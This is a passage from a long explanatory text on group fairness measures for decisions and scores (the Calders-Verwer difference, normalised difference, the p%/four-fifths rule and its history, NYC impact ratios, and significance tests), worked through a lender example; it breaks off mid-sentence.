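The first term covers pairs in which only the comparison group's member is approved, and the bracket covers ties. The lender's 900 applicants form 600 × 300 = 180,000 pairs with one member from each group. Only group A's member is approved in 28% of these pairs, only group B's in 18%, and the remaining 54% are ties. The AUC is therefore 0.28 + 0.54/2 = 0.55, and the CV score is 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10.

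The earlier comparison of the lender's scores, grouped into 20-point bands, gave group A 53% of the pairs. The two figures differ because the AUC for decisions depends on a single cut-off, while the AUC for scores uses the whole ranking.

### The normalised difference

A gap of 1 is possible only if the number of approvals equals the size of the comparison group. With any other number, the gap is smaller even if the lender gives one group complete priority. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015) therefore proposes dividing d by the largest gap possible at the overall selection rate.

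To find this maximum, imagine a queue in which everyone in group A stands ahead of everyone in group B. The lender's 330 approvals would all go to group A, giving selection rates of 55% and 0%, so the largest possible gap is 0.55. If the lender made more than 600 approvals, everyone in group A would succeed and all the refusals would fall on group B, so the gap would equal group B's refusal rate. Writing p for the overall selection rate, the two cases combine into

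d_max = min[p / (1 − π), (1 − p) / π].

The normalised difference is d / d_max. For the lender it is 0.10 / 0.55 = 0.18, so the gap is 18% of what it would be if group A had complete priority.

Žliobaitė was concerned that a model can appear fairer simply because it approves fewer people. The paper compares models trained on half of the Adult data and tested on the other half. The table gives the results for models that could use sex as an input.

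| | Share with positive label or prediction | CV score | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 24.7% | 0.199 | 0.544 |
| Logistic regression | 20.2% | 0.183 | 0.614 |
| Decision tree | 19.6% | 0.179 | 0.619 |
| Naive Bayes | 15.4% | 0.135 | 0.597 |

All three models have a lower CV score than the labels but a higher normalised difference, and Žliobaitė concludes that they amplify the discrimination in the data. The CV scores correctly show that the gap between men's and women's chances of a positive prediction shrank. But the models also made fewer positive predictions, and the remaining gap was a larger share of the maximum possible. The naive Bayes score of 0.135 is far below the 0.34 that Calders and Verwer obtained with the same type of classifier, so a single result is weak evidence about the method in general.

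Normalising does not remove the effect of the cut-off. When Žliobaitė varied the cut-off of a logistic regression model, the normalised difference stayed roughly constant over much of the range, but this does not hold for the lender's scores.

| Cut-off | Overall selection rate | CV score | Largest possible gap | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 36.7% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
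| 40 | 60% | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 20 | 83.3% | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.40 |

The last row uses the largest possible gap in group B's favour. Žliobaitė's formula always uses the largest possible gap in the comparison group's favour, which is 0.50 here, so it would give −0.20. When the groups differ in size, the formula can fall below −1, which Žliobaitė's survey lists as the lower limit. For example, it would give −2 if the lender approved all of group B and none of group A. An auditor who finds a negative gap should therefore swap π and 1 − π when calculating the maximum.

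In the survey, Žliobaitė tests the measures on artificial data with known amounts of discrimination and recommends the normalised difference. The ordinary difference performed poorly when one group or one outcome was much more common than the other. For example, if 90% of people belong to the protected group and 90% of all people receive the positive decision, the ordinary difference cannot exceed 0.11, even when the comparison group has complete priority. However, Žliobaitė defines discrimination in the test as the extent to which one group ranks ahead of the other, which is also the idea behind the normalised difference, so it is not surprising that this measure did best.

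The normalised difference can also exaggerate very small gaps. Suppose the lender refused only three of its 900 applicants, all from group B. The CV score would be 0.01, but the normalised difference would be 1, the maximum. If the lender had picked the three at random, all of them would come from group B about 4% of the time. Žliobaitė considers the ordinary difference adequate when the groups and outcomes are fairly balanced, and acknowledges that, outside research, it is simpler to use.

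### Choosing a tolerance

The definition of the CV score does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. In *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (2017), Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues explain that decisions count as unfair if a fairness index is worse than "a pre-specified level", but do not suggest a level. Themis-ml, a toolkit presented in FAccT's *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, reports a confidence interval with the difference by default. This helps users judge how precise the estimate is, but they must still decide how large a gap to accept.

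A single tolerance for all decisions is hard to justify, because the largest possible gap depends on the selection rate. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10 and the lender's current decisions just meet it. If the lender could make only 60 loans, it could give all of them to group A and still pass, with selection rates of 10% and 0%. It could also pass by approving everyone except 30 applicants from group B. The normalised difference would be 1 in both cases, but the lender that refused only three people would also fail under a fixed tolerance for that measure.

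A better approach is to choose a tolerance for each kind of decision after working out how many people it would affect. For the lender's 300 applicants from group B, a tolerance of 0.10 allows up to 30 fewer approvals than group A's rate would give, and 0.05 allows up to 15. Whether 15 is acceptable depends on how much a refusal harms the applicant, so a lender might reasonably set a stricter limit for mortgages than for small overdrafts.

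## The ratio measure: the p%-rule

The p%-rule measures the gap between two groups as a proportion. Let r = q₁/q₀ be the protected group's selection rate divided by the comparison group's. Decisions satisfy the rule, in the form given by Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, if

min(r, 1/r) ≥ p/100.

The left side is the selection ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher. It is 1 when the rates are equal and 0 when one group receives no positive decisions. Because the rule takes the smaller of r and 1/r, it applies whichever group has the lower rate. A 100%-rule is the same as statistical parity.

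For the lender, r = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and 1/r = 1.33, so the selection ratio is 0.75. The lender meets a 75%-rule but fails the 80%-rule, better known as the four-fifths rule. To pass, it would have to approve 32% of group B, or six more loans. If it kept the total at 330, it could pass by moving five approvals from group A to group B, which would give 235 approvals in group A and 95 in group B, a ratio of 0.81. Exact parity would require moving 20 approvals.

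An auditor can also calculate the ratio for the labels, as with the CV score. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, argue that a model's ratio should at least match the ratio in its data, because a lower ratio reinforces the existing inequality. The ratio of the lender's two base rates is 0.333/0.50 = 0.67, so the lender passes this test.

### One-sided and two-sided versions

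Some versions of the rule protect only one group. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) always divides the minority's selection rate by the majority's and defines a result of 0.8 or less as "disparate impact". If the lender's rates were reversed, with 40% of group B approved and 30% of group A, this ratio would be 1.33 and would not count as disparate impact. The two-sided ratio would still be 0.75. The paper reports some ratios above 1 in its experiments and comments that these should count as unfair to the majority, but its definition does not include them.

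The US employment guidelines of 1978 use a third version, which divides each group's rate by the highest group rate. With two groups, this is the same as the two-sided rule. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) objects that Feldman and colleagues changed the rule by putting the majority's rate in the denominator, since the majority does not always have the highest rate. For several groups, the paper suggests dividing every rate by the highest and reporting the smallest result.

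More than one group can fall short. When the lender's group A was split into two ethnic groups, the approval rates were 44% for A1, 32% for A2 and 30% for B. Dividing the other two rates by the highest, 44%, gives 0.73 for A2 and 0.68 for B, so both fall below four-fifths.

The versions also disagree about a ratio of exactly 0.8. In *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, Thomas (2009) describes an employer that selects all 5,000 members of one group and 4,000 of the 5,000 members of another. Thomas infers that there is no disparate impact, but under Feldman and colleagues' definition there is. The guidelines mention only rates below and above four-fifths. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitive and arithmetically simple, but ambiguous in both its definition and its use.

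### Where the number 80 came from

The rule began in California. Besse and colleagues date it to 1971, while the earliest mention Watkins and Chen could trace is from 1972. Both dates fit Thomas's account, in which a panel of 32 professionals assembled by the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission drew up the rule in 1971, and the commission published it in its guidelines on employee selection in October 1972.

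The federal government soon adopted the ratio. In a 1974 memo found by Watkins and Chen, the office overseeing federal contractors used it as a trigger for closer scrutiny. At the time, several federal agencies had their own guidelines on employment tests. Raghavan and Kim explain that four of them issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to establish a consistent position, and included the four-fifths rule. The agencies intended it as a rule of thumb for finding serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition of discrimination. They needed a way to set priorities because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alone faced an estimated 80,000 investigations a year. The EEOC now plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, though according to the National Law Review this would not affect how the other agencies apply them.

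Watkins and Chen could not find any official explanation for the choice of 80. The best available account is an anecdote they quote from Dan Biddle's 2005 handbook on employment testing. In it, some members of the Californian panel wanted a threshold of 70% and others wanted 90%, so they settled on 80%. The panel also compromised on whether to require a test of statistical significance. Its members wanted one, but the commission's enforcement staff could not realistically carry one out in every case. The 80% test therefore came first, and only a failure gave staff a reason to check for significance.

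If this account is right, the panel chose the number as a practical filter for a particular group of officials, rather than deriving it from evidence about how large a gap is harmful or how often a given gap results from discrimination.

Computer scientists later made the threshold adjustable. Feldman and colleagues treated 0.8 as one possible value, and Zafar and colleagues, citing Biddle's handbook, replaced 80 with a general p. But six of the seven fairness toolkits (software packages for checking models) that Watkins and Chen examined still suggested an 80% threshold. The exception was Microsoft's Fairlearn. Another toolkit, Aequitas, applied the corresponding range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including the ratio of false positive rates. A developer who uses p = 80 for loans or medical treatment needs a separate reason for it, since the panel was thinking about jobs.

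### How the ratio behaves

If the lender refuses everyone, both selection rates are zero and the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The p%-rule then cannot be applied, even though the decisions satisfy statistical parity and the CV score is zero. An auditor who calculates the ratio automatically for each branch of a bank, for example, needs to decide in advance how to report a branch that approved nobody.

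A more common difficulty is that the ratio depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals, whereas switching between them changes only the sign of the CV score. The lender approves 40% of group A and 30% of group B, and 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The same decisions give refusal rates of 60% and 70%, and 0.60/0.70 = 0.86, which passes.

Watkins and Chen also discuss this problem, but they mistakenly give the relabelled ratio as the reciprocal of the original. The reciprocal of 0.75 is 1.33, whereas group B's refusal rate divided by group A's is 0.70/0.60 = 1.17.

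The next table shows both ratios at the four cut-offs considered earlier, with the lower rate always divided by the higher.

| Cut-off | Approval rates (A, B) | Ratio of approval rates | Ratio of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20%, 5% | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 60 | 40%, 30% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 60%, 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 80%, 90% | 0.89 | 0.50 |

At a cut-off of 20, the lender passes on approvals even though it refuses applicants from group A twice as often as applicants from group B. To see when each ratio is stricter, suppose q₁ is the lower approval rate. The ratio of approval rates is smaller than the ratio of refusal rates if

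q₁/q₀ < (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁).

Multiplying out and rearranging gives (q₀ − q₁)(1 − q₀ − q₁) > 0. Since q₀ is greater than q₁, this holds whenever the two approval rates add up to less than 1. Comparing approvals is therefore stricter when most people are refused, and comparing refusals is stricter when most are approved.

The choice of outcome used to compute the ratio matters a great deal when the unwanted outcome is rare. Suppose a tax office investigates 2% of one group and 1% of another. The positive decision is to be left alone, and the ratio of the two groups' rates for that outcome is 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99. The office would therefore pass almost any p%-rule, even though it investigates one group twice as often and the ratio of investigation rates is 0.5. In such cases the auditor should also report the ratio for the unwanted outcome.

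Ratios also multiply across the stages of a selection process. In the earlier two-stage example, the ratio was 1 at the first screening and 0.75 at the loan officer's stage, so the ratio for the whole process is 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. Small shortfalls can therefore accumulate. If the same group were behind at both stages with a ratio of 0.85, each stage would pass the four-fifths rule, but the whole process would have a ratio of about 0.72 and fail.

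The ratio changes in jumps, because a small change in a model affects it only if someone moves from refusal to approval or the reverse. Zafar and colleagues point out that this makes the rule hard to build directly into training, so they train with a smoother substitute.

### Predicting a person's group

Feldman and colleagues relate the ratio to how accurately someone could guess a person's group. In their example, Bob has to check decisions that Alice makes with an algorithm, without seeing how it works. He tries to predict each person's group from the other recorded facts. If he can't do much better than chance, no algorithm that relies only on those facts can produce a large gap between the groups.

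They measure Bob's success by the balanced error rate (BER), the average of his error rates in the two groups. Random guessing gives a BER of 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be less informative, because Bob could be right about two thirds of the lender's applicants just by placing everyone in group A. His BER would still be 0.5, since he would be wrong about everyone in group B.

One simple way to guess is to use the decision itself, placing approved applicants in the comparison group and refused applicants in the protected group. For the lender, this is wrong for the 60% of group A who were refused and the 30% of group B who were approved, so the BER is 0.45. In general,

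BER = ½[(1 − q₀) + q₁] = ½ − ½(q₀ − q₁),

which is one half minus half the CV score.

Now suppose the decisions have a ratio q₁/q₀ of 0.8 or less. Then q₀ is at least 1.25q₁, the gap q₀ − q₁ is at least q₁/4, and the formula gives

BER ≤ ½ − q₁/8.

For the lender, the right side is 0.5 − 0.30/8 = 0.4625. The actual BER of 0.45 is below this, as it must be when the ratio is 0.75.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose Bob can predict group with a BER at or below the threshold, where q₁ is the share of the protected group that he wrongly places in the comparison group. If Alice approved everyone he places in the comparison group and refused the rest, her decisions would have a ratio of 0.8 or less, even though she never looked at anyone's recorded group.

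Bob can therefore run a test using only the data. He trains a program to predict group with the lowest BER he can achieve, estimates q₁ from the data, and compares his BER with the threshold ½ − q₁/8. If his BER is above the threshold, he certifies the data as safe from disparate impact.

Suppose another lender approves 30% of its protected group and the best possible BER is 0.48. The threshold is again 0.4625, so Bob certifies the data. At that BER, no decision rule based on these facts can produce a gap of more than 4 percentage points. The lender can therefore approve at most 34% of the comparison group, so the ratio is at least 0.88.

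However, the certificate would not cover a much more selective rule. If the lender approved only 5% of the protected group, it could approve 9% of the comparison group, a ratio of 0.56. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their result becomes uninformative as the protected group's selection rate approaches zero. The test is therefore little use for highly competitive jobs, unless the data contain almost no information about group membership.

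The certificate also depends on Bob finding a nearly optimal predictor, because a poor one would make the data look safer than they are. Feldman and colleagues tried the test on the Adult data, 1,000 German credit records and the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters. They trained three types of classifier on each original data set and on 20 versions of it, altered to hide group membership to different degrees. The test wrongly certified only a few cases, all very close to the threshold.

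### Applying the ratio to scores

The p%-rule requires a yes-or-no decision, but many hiring tools only score candidates. New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year, so it needed a measure for both kinds of tool. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines one "impact ratio" for tools that make yes-or-no decisions and another for tools that score candidates.

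If a tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the federal guidelines. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of members scoring above it. The auditor then divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. Auditors must calculate the ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Employers must publish the results, but the rule sets no minimum ratio.

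One of the department's examples is a tool that scores candidates for "culture fit". Of 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of 76 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. The gaps are much larger between the combined categories. Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. But the sample has only 12 Asian women and 16 Hispanic men, so a few candidates could change this ratio considerably.

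The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they justify this and still report the category's size and rate. In another of the department's examples, a tool screens more than 2,500 CVs. It selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, whose ratio of 0.789 is the only one below 0.8. One more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor could omit this ratio to avoid drawing attention to an unreliable figure, but that would also make a small group easier to overlook.

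Using the median means the auditor doesn't have to guess where an employer will set its cut-off. It also largely removes the problem of relabelling. If no candidates tie at the median, half the sample is above it and half below. For two groups of equal size, their scoring rates then add up to 1, and the ratio is the same whether the auditor counts people above or below the median.

The disadvantage is that the median may be far from the cut-off an employer actually uses. If the lender's scores are spread evenly within each 20-point band, the median is about 49. Around 309 applicants in group A (51.5%) and 141 in group B (47%) score above it, which gives an impact ratio of 0.91. At the lender's cut-off of 60 the ratio is 0.75, and at 80 it is 0.25.

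Tied scores can also make the impact ratio undefined. If a tool gives the top score to 60% of candidates, the median is the top score and nobody scores above it. Every group's scoring rate is then zero, even if the tool gave the top score to most of the men and few of the women. For a tool with only a few possible scores, the auditor should also compare the share of each group that receives each score.

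## How the two measures relate and which to use

The CV score and the selection ratio compare the same two rates, so anyone who knows the higher rate can work out one measure from the other. Let a be the higher selection rate and r the selection ratio. The lower rate is then ar, and the size of the gap, ignoring its sign, is

d = a − ar = a(1 − r).

For the lender, this is 0.40 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.10. Group B's approval rate is 10 percentage points lower than group A's, a relative shortfall (1 − r) of 25%.

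The formula also holds for three or more groups if both measures compare the highest rate with the lowest. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the Fairlearn toolkit, gives an example with three groups in which the difference is 0.25 and the ratio is two thirds. Since a = d/(1 − r), the highest rate must be 75% and the lowest 50%. The two measures together therefore determine the highest and lowest rates, except at exact parity, where the formula for a becomes 0/0.

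### What a limit on one measure guarantees

Under the four-fifths rule, the ratio r is at least 0.8, so the difference d is at most 0.2a, where a is the higher rate. A limit on the difference gives a weaker guarantee about the ratio, because if d is at most ε, then r is at least 1 − ε/a, and this bound falls as a falls. When a is no larger than ε, r can take any value from 0 to 1.

| Higher selection rate | Largest difference under the four-fifths rule | Lowest ratio if the difference is at most 0.10 |
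|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0 |

Researchers often use a tolerance of about 0.10 for the Calders-Verwer score, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes as a research convention, not a legal standard. This tolerance is as strict as the four-fifths rule when the higher rate is 50%. The four-fifths rule is stricter when the higher rate is below 50% and looser when it is above. The lender's higher rate is 40%, so a gap of 0.10 would meet the tolerance but fail the four-fifths rule.

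Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, conclude that limiting the ratio is more restrictive than limiting the difference. This is true if the same number T limits both d and 1 − r, because d = a(1 − r), which can't exceed 1 − r. It may not hold for the thresholds people use, 0.10 for d and 0.20 for 1 − r. They also claim that if a classifier's 1 − r is within T, its d is within any smaller tolerance, but this should be any larger tolerance.

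How closely the measures track each other depends on the range of the rates. Yeh and colleagues prove that if both rates lie between L and U, then 1 − r lies between d/U and d/(L + d), where d is the difference between the rates and r is their ratio. For example, if the difference is 0.05 and both rates are between 85% and 94%, the ratio must be between 0.944 and 0.947, so reporting it adds almost no information. If both rates are instead between 1% and 10%, the same difference allows a ratio anywhere from 0.17 to 0.50.

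The two measures agree fully only at exact parity, where d = 0 and r = 1 are the same condition, so *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which presents a method for training fair classifiers, uses a single training objective for both.

Away from parity, each limit also restricts how well the decision reveals a person's group. The guess described in the previous section, which places approved applicants in group A and refused ones in group B, is wrong for 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that limiting either measure is equivalent to setting a minimum for a weighted average of these two error rates. For the difference, both weights are always one half. For a minimum ratio τ, the condition is

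[τ × (error rate in A) + (error rate in B)] / (1 + τ) ≥ τ / (1 + τ).

With τ = 0.8, the weights are 4/9 and 5/9 and the minimum is 0.444. The lender's average is 0.433, so it fails, as it should. This minimum depends only on τ, whereas the threshold Feldman and colleagues derived also depends on the protected group's selection rate.

### Opposite rankings

The two measures can differ on which of two systems is more unequal. Raghavan and Kim compare two hiring processes that each select white applicants at a higher rate than black applicants.

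| | Higher rate | Lower rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very selective process | 2% | 1.5% | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| Less selective process | 90% | 73% | 0.17 | 0.81 |

The less selective process has a difference 34 times as large, but only the very selective one fails the four-fifths rule. If 10,000 black applicants went through each process, closing the gap would give jobs to 50 more of them in the very selective process and 1,700 more in the less selective one. Raghavan and Kim say it is hard to judge the two cases without knowing more about the jobs, but they doubt that the very selective process is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

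Such reversals can occur only if the two models' higher rates differ. They cannot occur if both models approve the same number of people from the same pool and disadvantage the same group. Because the total is fixed, the model with the larger gap approves more people from the favoured group and fewer from the other, so it has both a larger difference and a lower ratio. A developer choosing between models can therefore avoid the problem by setting the models' cut-offs to approve equal numbers.

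Reversals also occur in practice. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) compares the error rates of five face-recognition systems for women and men. Among white people, one system had error rates of 23.3% for women and 13.8% for men, and another had 4.2% and 1.2%. Of the five systems, the first had the largest difference but the most equal ratio of women's error rate to men's (1.7), while the second had the smallest difference but the least equal ratio (3.5). If we compare success rates instead, the ratios are 0.89 and 0.97, so the second, more accurate system looks fairer on both measures.

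The choice of measure can also determine which cases an investigator examines. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, searched 1,000 German credit records for circumstances in which a protected group did worse than others, and ranked the results by several measures. All the measures agree on whether a group did worse, but they rank the cases differently, and an investigator may have time only for the highest-ranked ones.

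The rankings by difference and by ratio of approval rates overlapped considerably, while those by ratio of approval rates and by ratio of refusal rates overlapped least. The top 1,000 cases by approval ratio left out a case in which the protected group's refusal rate was 7.8 times the other group's. A refusal ratio of 2.1 was enough to enter the top 1,000 by that measure. In these data, the choice between approvals and refusals mattered more than the choice between a difference and a ratio of approval rates.

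### How selectivity affects the measures

As the lender's scores showed, both measures change with the cut-off. James Scanlan's Federalist Society article *Is the Disparate Impact Doctrine Unconstitutionally Vague?* considers a test that 80% of white candidates and 63% of minority candidates pass. If both groups' scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, lowering the cut-off until 95% of white candidates pass would raise the minority pass rate to about 87%. The table adds two stricter cut-offs, calculated from the same distributions.

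| White pass rate | Minority pass rate | Difference | Ratio of pass rates | Minority failure rate ÷ white failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.31 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.19 | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 63% | 0.17 | 0.79 | 1.85 |
| 95% | 87% | 0.08 | 0.92 | 2.6 |

As the test gets easier, the pass rates become more equal in relative terms and the failure rates become less equal. The difference between the two groups' pass rates is small when almost everyone passes or almost everyone fails, and largest in between. Scanlan argues that US agencies have overlooked this pattern. They encouraged mortgage lenders to relax their criteria but monitored fairness by comparing rejection rates, so a lender that followed the advice could appear more discriminatory. These patterns are only tendencies, and the example lender's scores depart from them, since lowering its cut-off eventually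 gives group A the lower pass rate.

Žliobaitė's test on artificial data also shows the effect of selectivity. Each run created 10,000 people with random scores and group membership. To add 50% discrimination, for example, the program picked half of them at random and reassigned their groups so that the comparison group had all the highest scores within that half. It then gave the positive decision to the people with the highest scores overall. Žliobaitė varied the amount of discrimination, the overall selection rate and the size of the protected group, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. Ideally, a measure would depend only on the amount of discrimination.

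The expected results follow from the design. With 50% discrimination and two groups of equal size, they are as follows.

| Overall selection rate | Comparison group | Protected group | Difference | Ratio | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 95% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The normalised difference was the most stable measure in the simulations, while the ordinary difference did poorly when the groups or outcomes were unbalanced. The ratio was very sensitive to both kinds of imbalance. When the protected group made up 90% of the people and only 10% of people were selected, the ratio indicated severe discrimination even when there was very little. For example, 10% discrimination then produces expected selection rates of 9% for the protected group and 19% for the comparison group, a ratio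 of 0.47. Dividing the protected group's rate by the overall rate instead gave steadier results but could still exaggerate discrimination.

Žliobaitė advises against all ratios because they are hard to interpret and easily mislead. One complaint is that the ratio of the protected group's rate to the comparison group's rate ranges from 0 to 1 when the protected group's rate is lower, but from 1 to infinity when it is higher. The two-sided selection ratio avoids this asymmetry. Taking the logarithm also avoids it, because a halving and a doubling are then equally far from zero.

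The simulation gives less support for preferring the ordinary difference. In the table, the ratio is the same at selection rates of 10% and 50%, while the difference is five times as large at 50%. For equal groups and scarce goods, the ratio is steadier than the difference, even by Žliobaitė's own definition of discrimination.

### The case for the difference

The main advantage of the difference is that multiplying it by the size of the protected group gives the number of people a gap affects. A ratio of 0.75 could mean 50 or 2,500 lost jobs per 10,000 applicants, depending on the higher of the two groups' hiring rates.

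The difference also remains informative when a rate is zero. If a lender approves nobody in group B, the ratio is zero whether it approves 1% of group A or 90%, but the difference is 0.01 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. If the lender approves nobody in either group, the ratio is undefined, a problem that *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) mentions. Yeh and colleagues sensibly treat two rates of zero as parity.

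The Calders-Verwer score has the same size for approvals and refusals, so nobody can improve it by relabelling the outcome. Menon and Williamson also point out that its two weights are always one half, so a developer can change the tolerance without changing the quantity that the training program has to control.

The Calders-Verwer score's main weakness is that it can make serious inequality look trivial when the good is scarce. If an employer hires 2% of one group and nobody from the other, the difference is only 0.02. The score also shrinks when an organisation becomes more selective without becoming fairer. Suppose the lender ran short of money and funded a random half of the applicants it had approved. The approval rates would fall to 20% and 15%, and the difference would halve to 0.05. But the ratio would stay at 0.75, because group B's applicants would still be three-quarters as likely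 as group A's to get a loan.

### The case for the ratio

The ratio expresses relative disadvantage, which is often what matters when few people can succeed. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that wrongly labels 2% of black defendants and 1% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. The difference is only 0.01, but an innocent black defendant is twice as likely to receive the wrong label. Yeh and colleagues also asked five research teams why they had used the difference in training, and all five said they were following earlier papers.

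Yeh and colleagues generated 1.5 million models with random parameters for each of several tasks, using records of criminal defendants and of political statements. When they removed group membership and closely related facts from the inputs, the differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates covered a much narrower range, but the ratios could still take almost any value. They infer that a limit on the difference may have little effect, because many models would meet it anyway. However, random models do not show which models a developer is likely to build.

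When Yeh and colleagues trained models with an added penalty for unfairness, training on the difference and training on the ratio led to nearly the same results. When they used a method designed to guarantee a fairness limit with high confidence, some models trained on the difference had small differences but widely varying ratios. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless an application gives a specific reason to use the difference. However, their experiments concern error rates and accuracy, and developers try to push error rates towards zero, where the ratio is especially sensitive. Their advice therefore applies better to scarce goods than to selection in general.

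When most applicants are approved, the ratio of approval rates is a poor guide. If a bank approves at least 80% of the protected group, it can't fail the four-fifths rule by disadvantaging that group, even if it approves everyone else. The ratio of refusal rates would show the gap, but it can stay the same when the difference in approval rates shrinks. If a lender with approval rates of 40% and 30% then approved a random half of the applicants it had refused, the rates would rise to 70% and 65%. The difference would halve, but the ratio of refusal rates would stay at 0.86. A ratio is also less reliable when the rates are very low, because a few decisions can change it considerably.

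### Choosing for a particular decision

For scarce goods, such as places on a competitive course, the ratio of selection rates is the better main measure because it reveals exclusion that a fixed limit on their difference would miss. The number of people affected should accompany it, since a ratio of 0.75 may mean a handful of places or several hundred.

When almost everyone succeeds, the ratio of approval rates can be close to 1 even if one group gets the unfavourable outcome twice as often as the other, as in the earlier tax example. The difference between the groups' rates and the ratio of their refusal rates are both more useful here. According to Scanlan, official guidance on the US employment guidelines allows a similar comparison of unfavourable outcomes when success is so common that nobody could violate the four-fifths rule.

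For penalties, the clearest approach is to count the penalty itself and, when a policy changes, to compare both the difference and the ratio. Suppose a school suspends 10% of one group and 5% of another, then relaxes its rules and suspends 4% and 1%. The difference falls from 5 points to 3, while the ratio of suspension rates rises from 2 to 4. The reform spares students in both groups, and spares more in the group with the higher rate if the groups are the same size, but the remaining suspensions are distributed more unequally. Reporting only the ratio would make the reform look like a failure, but leaving it out would hide the increase in relative inequality.

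The report should also state which outcome it counts and which group's rate is in the numerator. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* always divides the rates in the same order, so a low ratio is bad for minority applicants when the model predicts who will pass the bar exam, but a high ratio is bad for them when it predicts who will default on a loan.

There is usually little reason to report only one measure. Yeh and colleagues recommend giving the ratio alongside the difference, and an auditor can easily add the rates and group sizes used to calculate both. A reader who cares more about refusals can then calculate the ratio of refusal rates.

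An organisation that needs a fixed rule can also set limits on both measures. If it requires a ratio of at least 0.8 and a difference of at most 0.10, the ratio is the stricter limit when the higher rate is below 50%, and the difference is stricter above that. If the lender approved 40% of group A, it would have to approve at least 32% of group B. If it approved 90% of group A, it would have to approve at least 80% of group B, compared with 72% under the four-fifths rule alone.

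## Judging whether a gap matters: chance and the law

The selection rates an auditor observes depend partly on chance, even if the lender's model always gives the same answer to the same facts, because a different 900 people will apply next year. Before drawing conclusions from a gap of 10 percentage points, an auditor should check how likely a gap that large would be if both groups had the same underlying chance of approval. If it would be unlikely, the law may require the organisation to justify whatever caused the gap.

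### Testing a gap for chance

The two-proportion z-test divides the observed difference by the typical size of a difference due to chance alone. If both groups had the same probability of approval, the best estimate of it would be the overall selection rate, p = 330/900 = 36.7%. With N₁ people in the protected group and N₀ in the comparison group, the typical chance difference, or standard error, is

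√[p(1 − p)(1/N₁ + 1/N₀)].

For the lender this is √[0.367 × 0.633 × (1/300 + 1/600)] = 0.034, so z = 0.10/0.034 = 2.9.

If the underlying rates were equal, z would follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. It would be more than 1.96 away from zero about 5% of the time, and more than 2.9 away about 0.3% of the time. That 0.3% is the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, although Raghavan and Kim also list 10% and 1% as conventional cut-offs.

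A lender with a tenth of the applicants and the same approval rates would approve 24 of 60 people in group A and 9 of 30 in group B. Its z would be only 0.9 and its p-value 35%, so chance could easily explain the gap. When the rates stay the same, z grows with the square root of the number of applicants.

The p-value is calculated by assuming that the lender treats the groups equally, so a p-value of 0.3% does not mean there is a 0.3% chance that it does. The test also does not identify the cause of a gap. In the earlier example where the lender approved half of its high-income applicants and a fifth of its low-income ones, z is 2.9 for the whole pool but zero within each income band.

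### Small pools

The bell-shaped curve is a poor approximation when only a few people succeed. Fisher's exact test avoids this approximation by treating the number of successes as fixed and counting the ways they could be distributed among the applicants.

Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply. Firm 1 has 100 applicants of each sex and Firm 2 has 10 of each. Both have a selection ratio of 0.67, so both fail the four-fifths rule. But if Firm 2 had given one of its jobs to a woman instead of a man, it would have hired three women and two men, and it would have failed the rule because of a disadvantage to men. The same change at Firm 1 would leave 29 men and 21 women, a ratio of 0.72, so it would still fail because of a disadvantage to women.

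There are 15,504 ways to choose five people from Firm 2's 20 applicants. If k of them are women, the number of ways is

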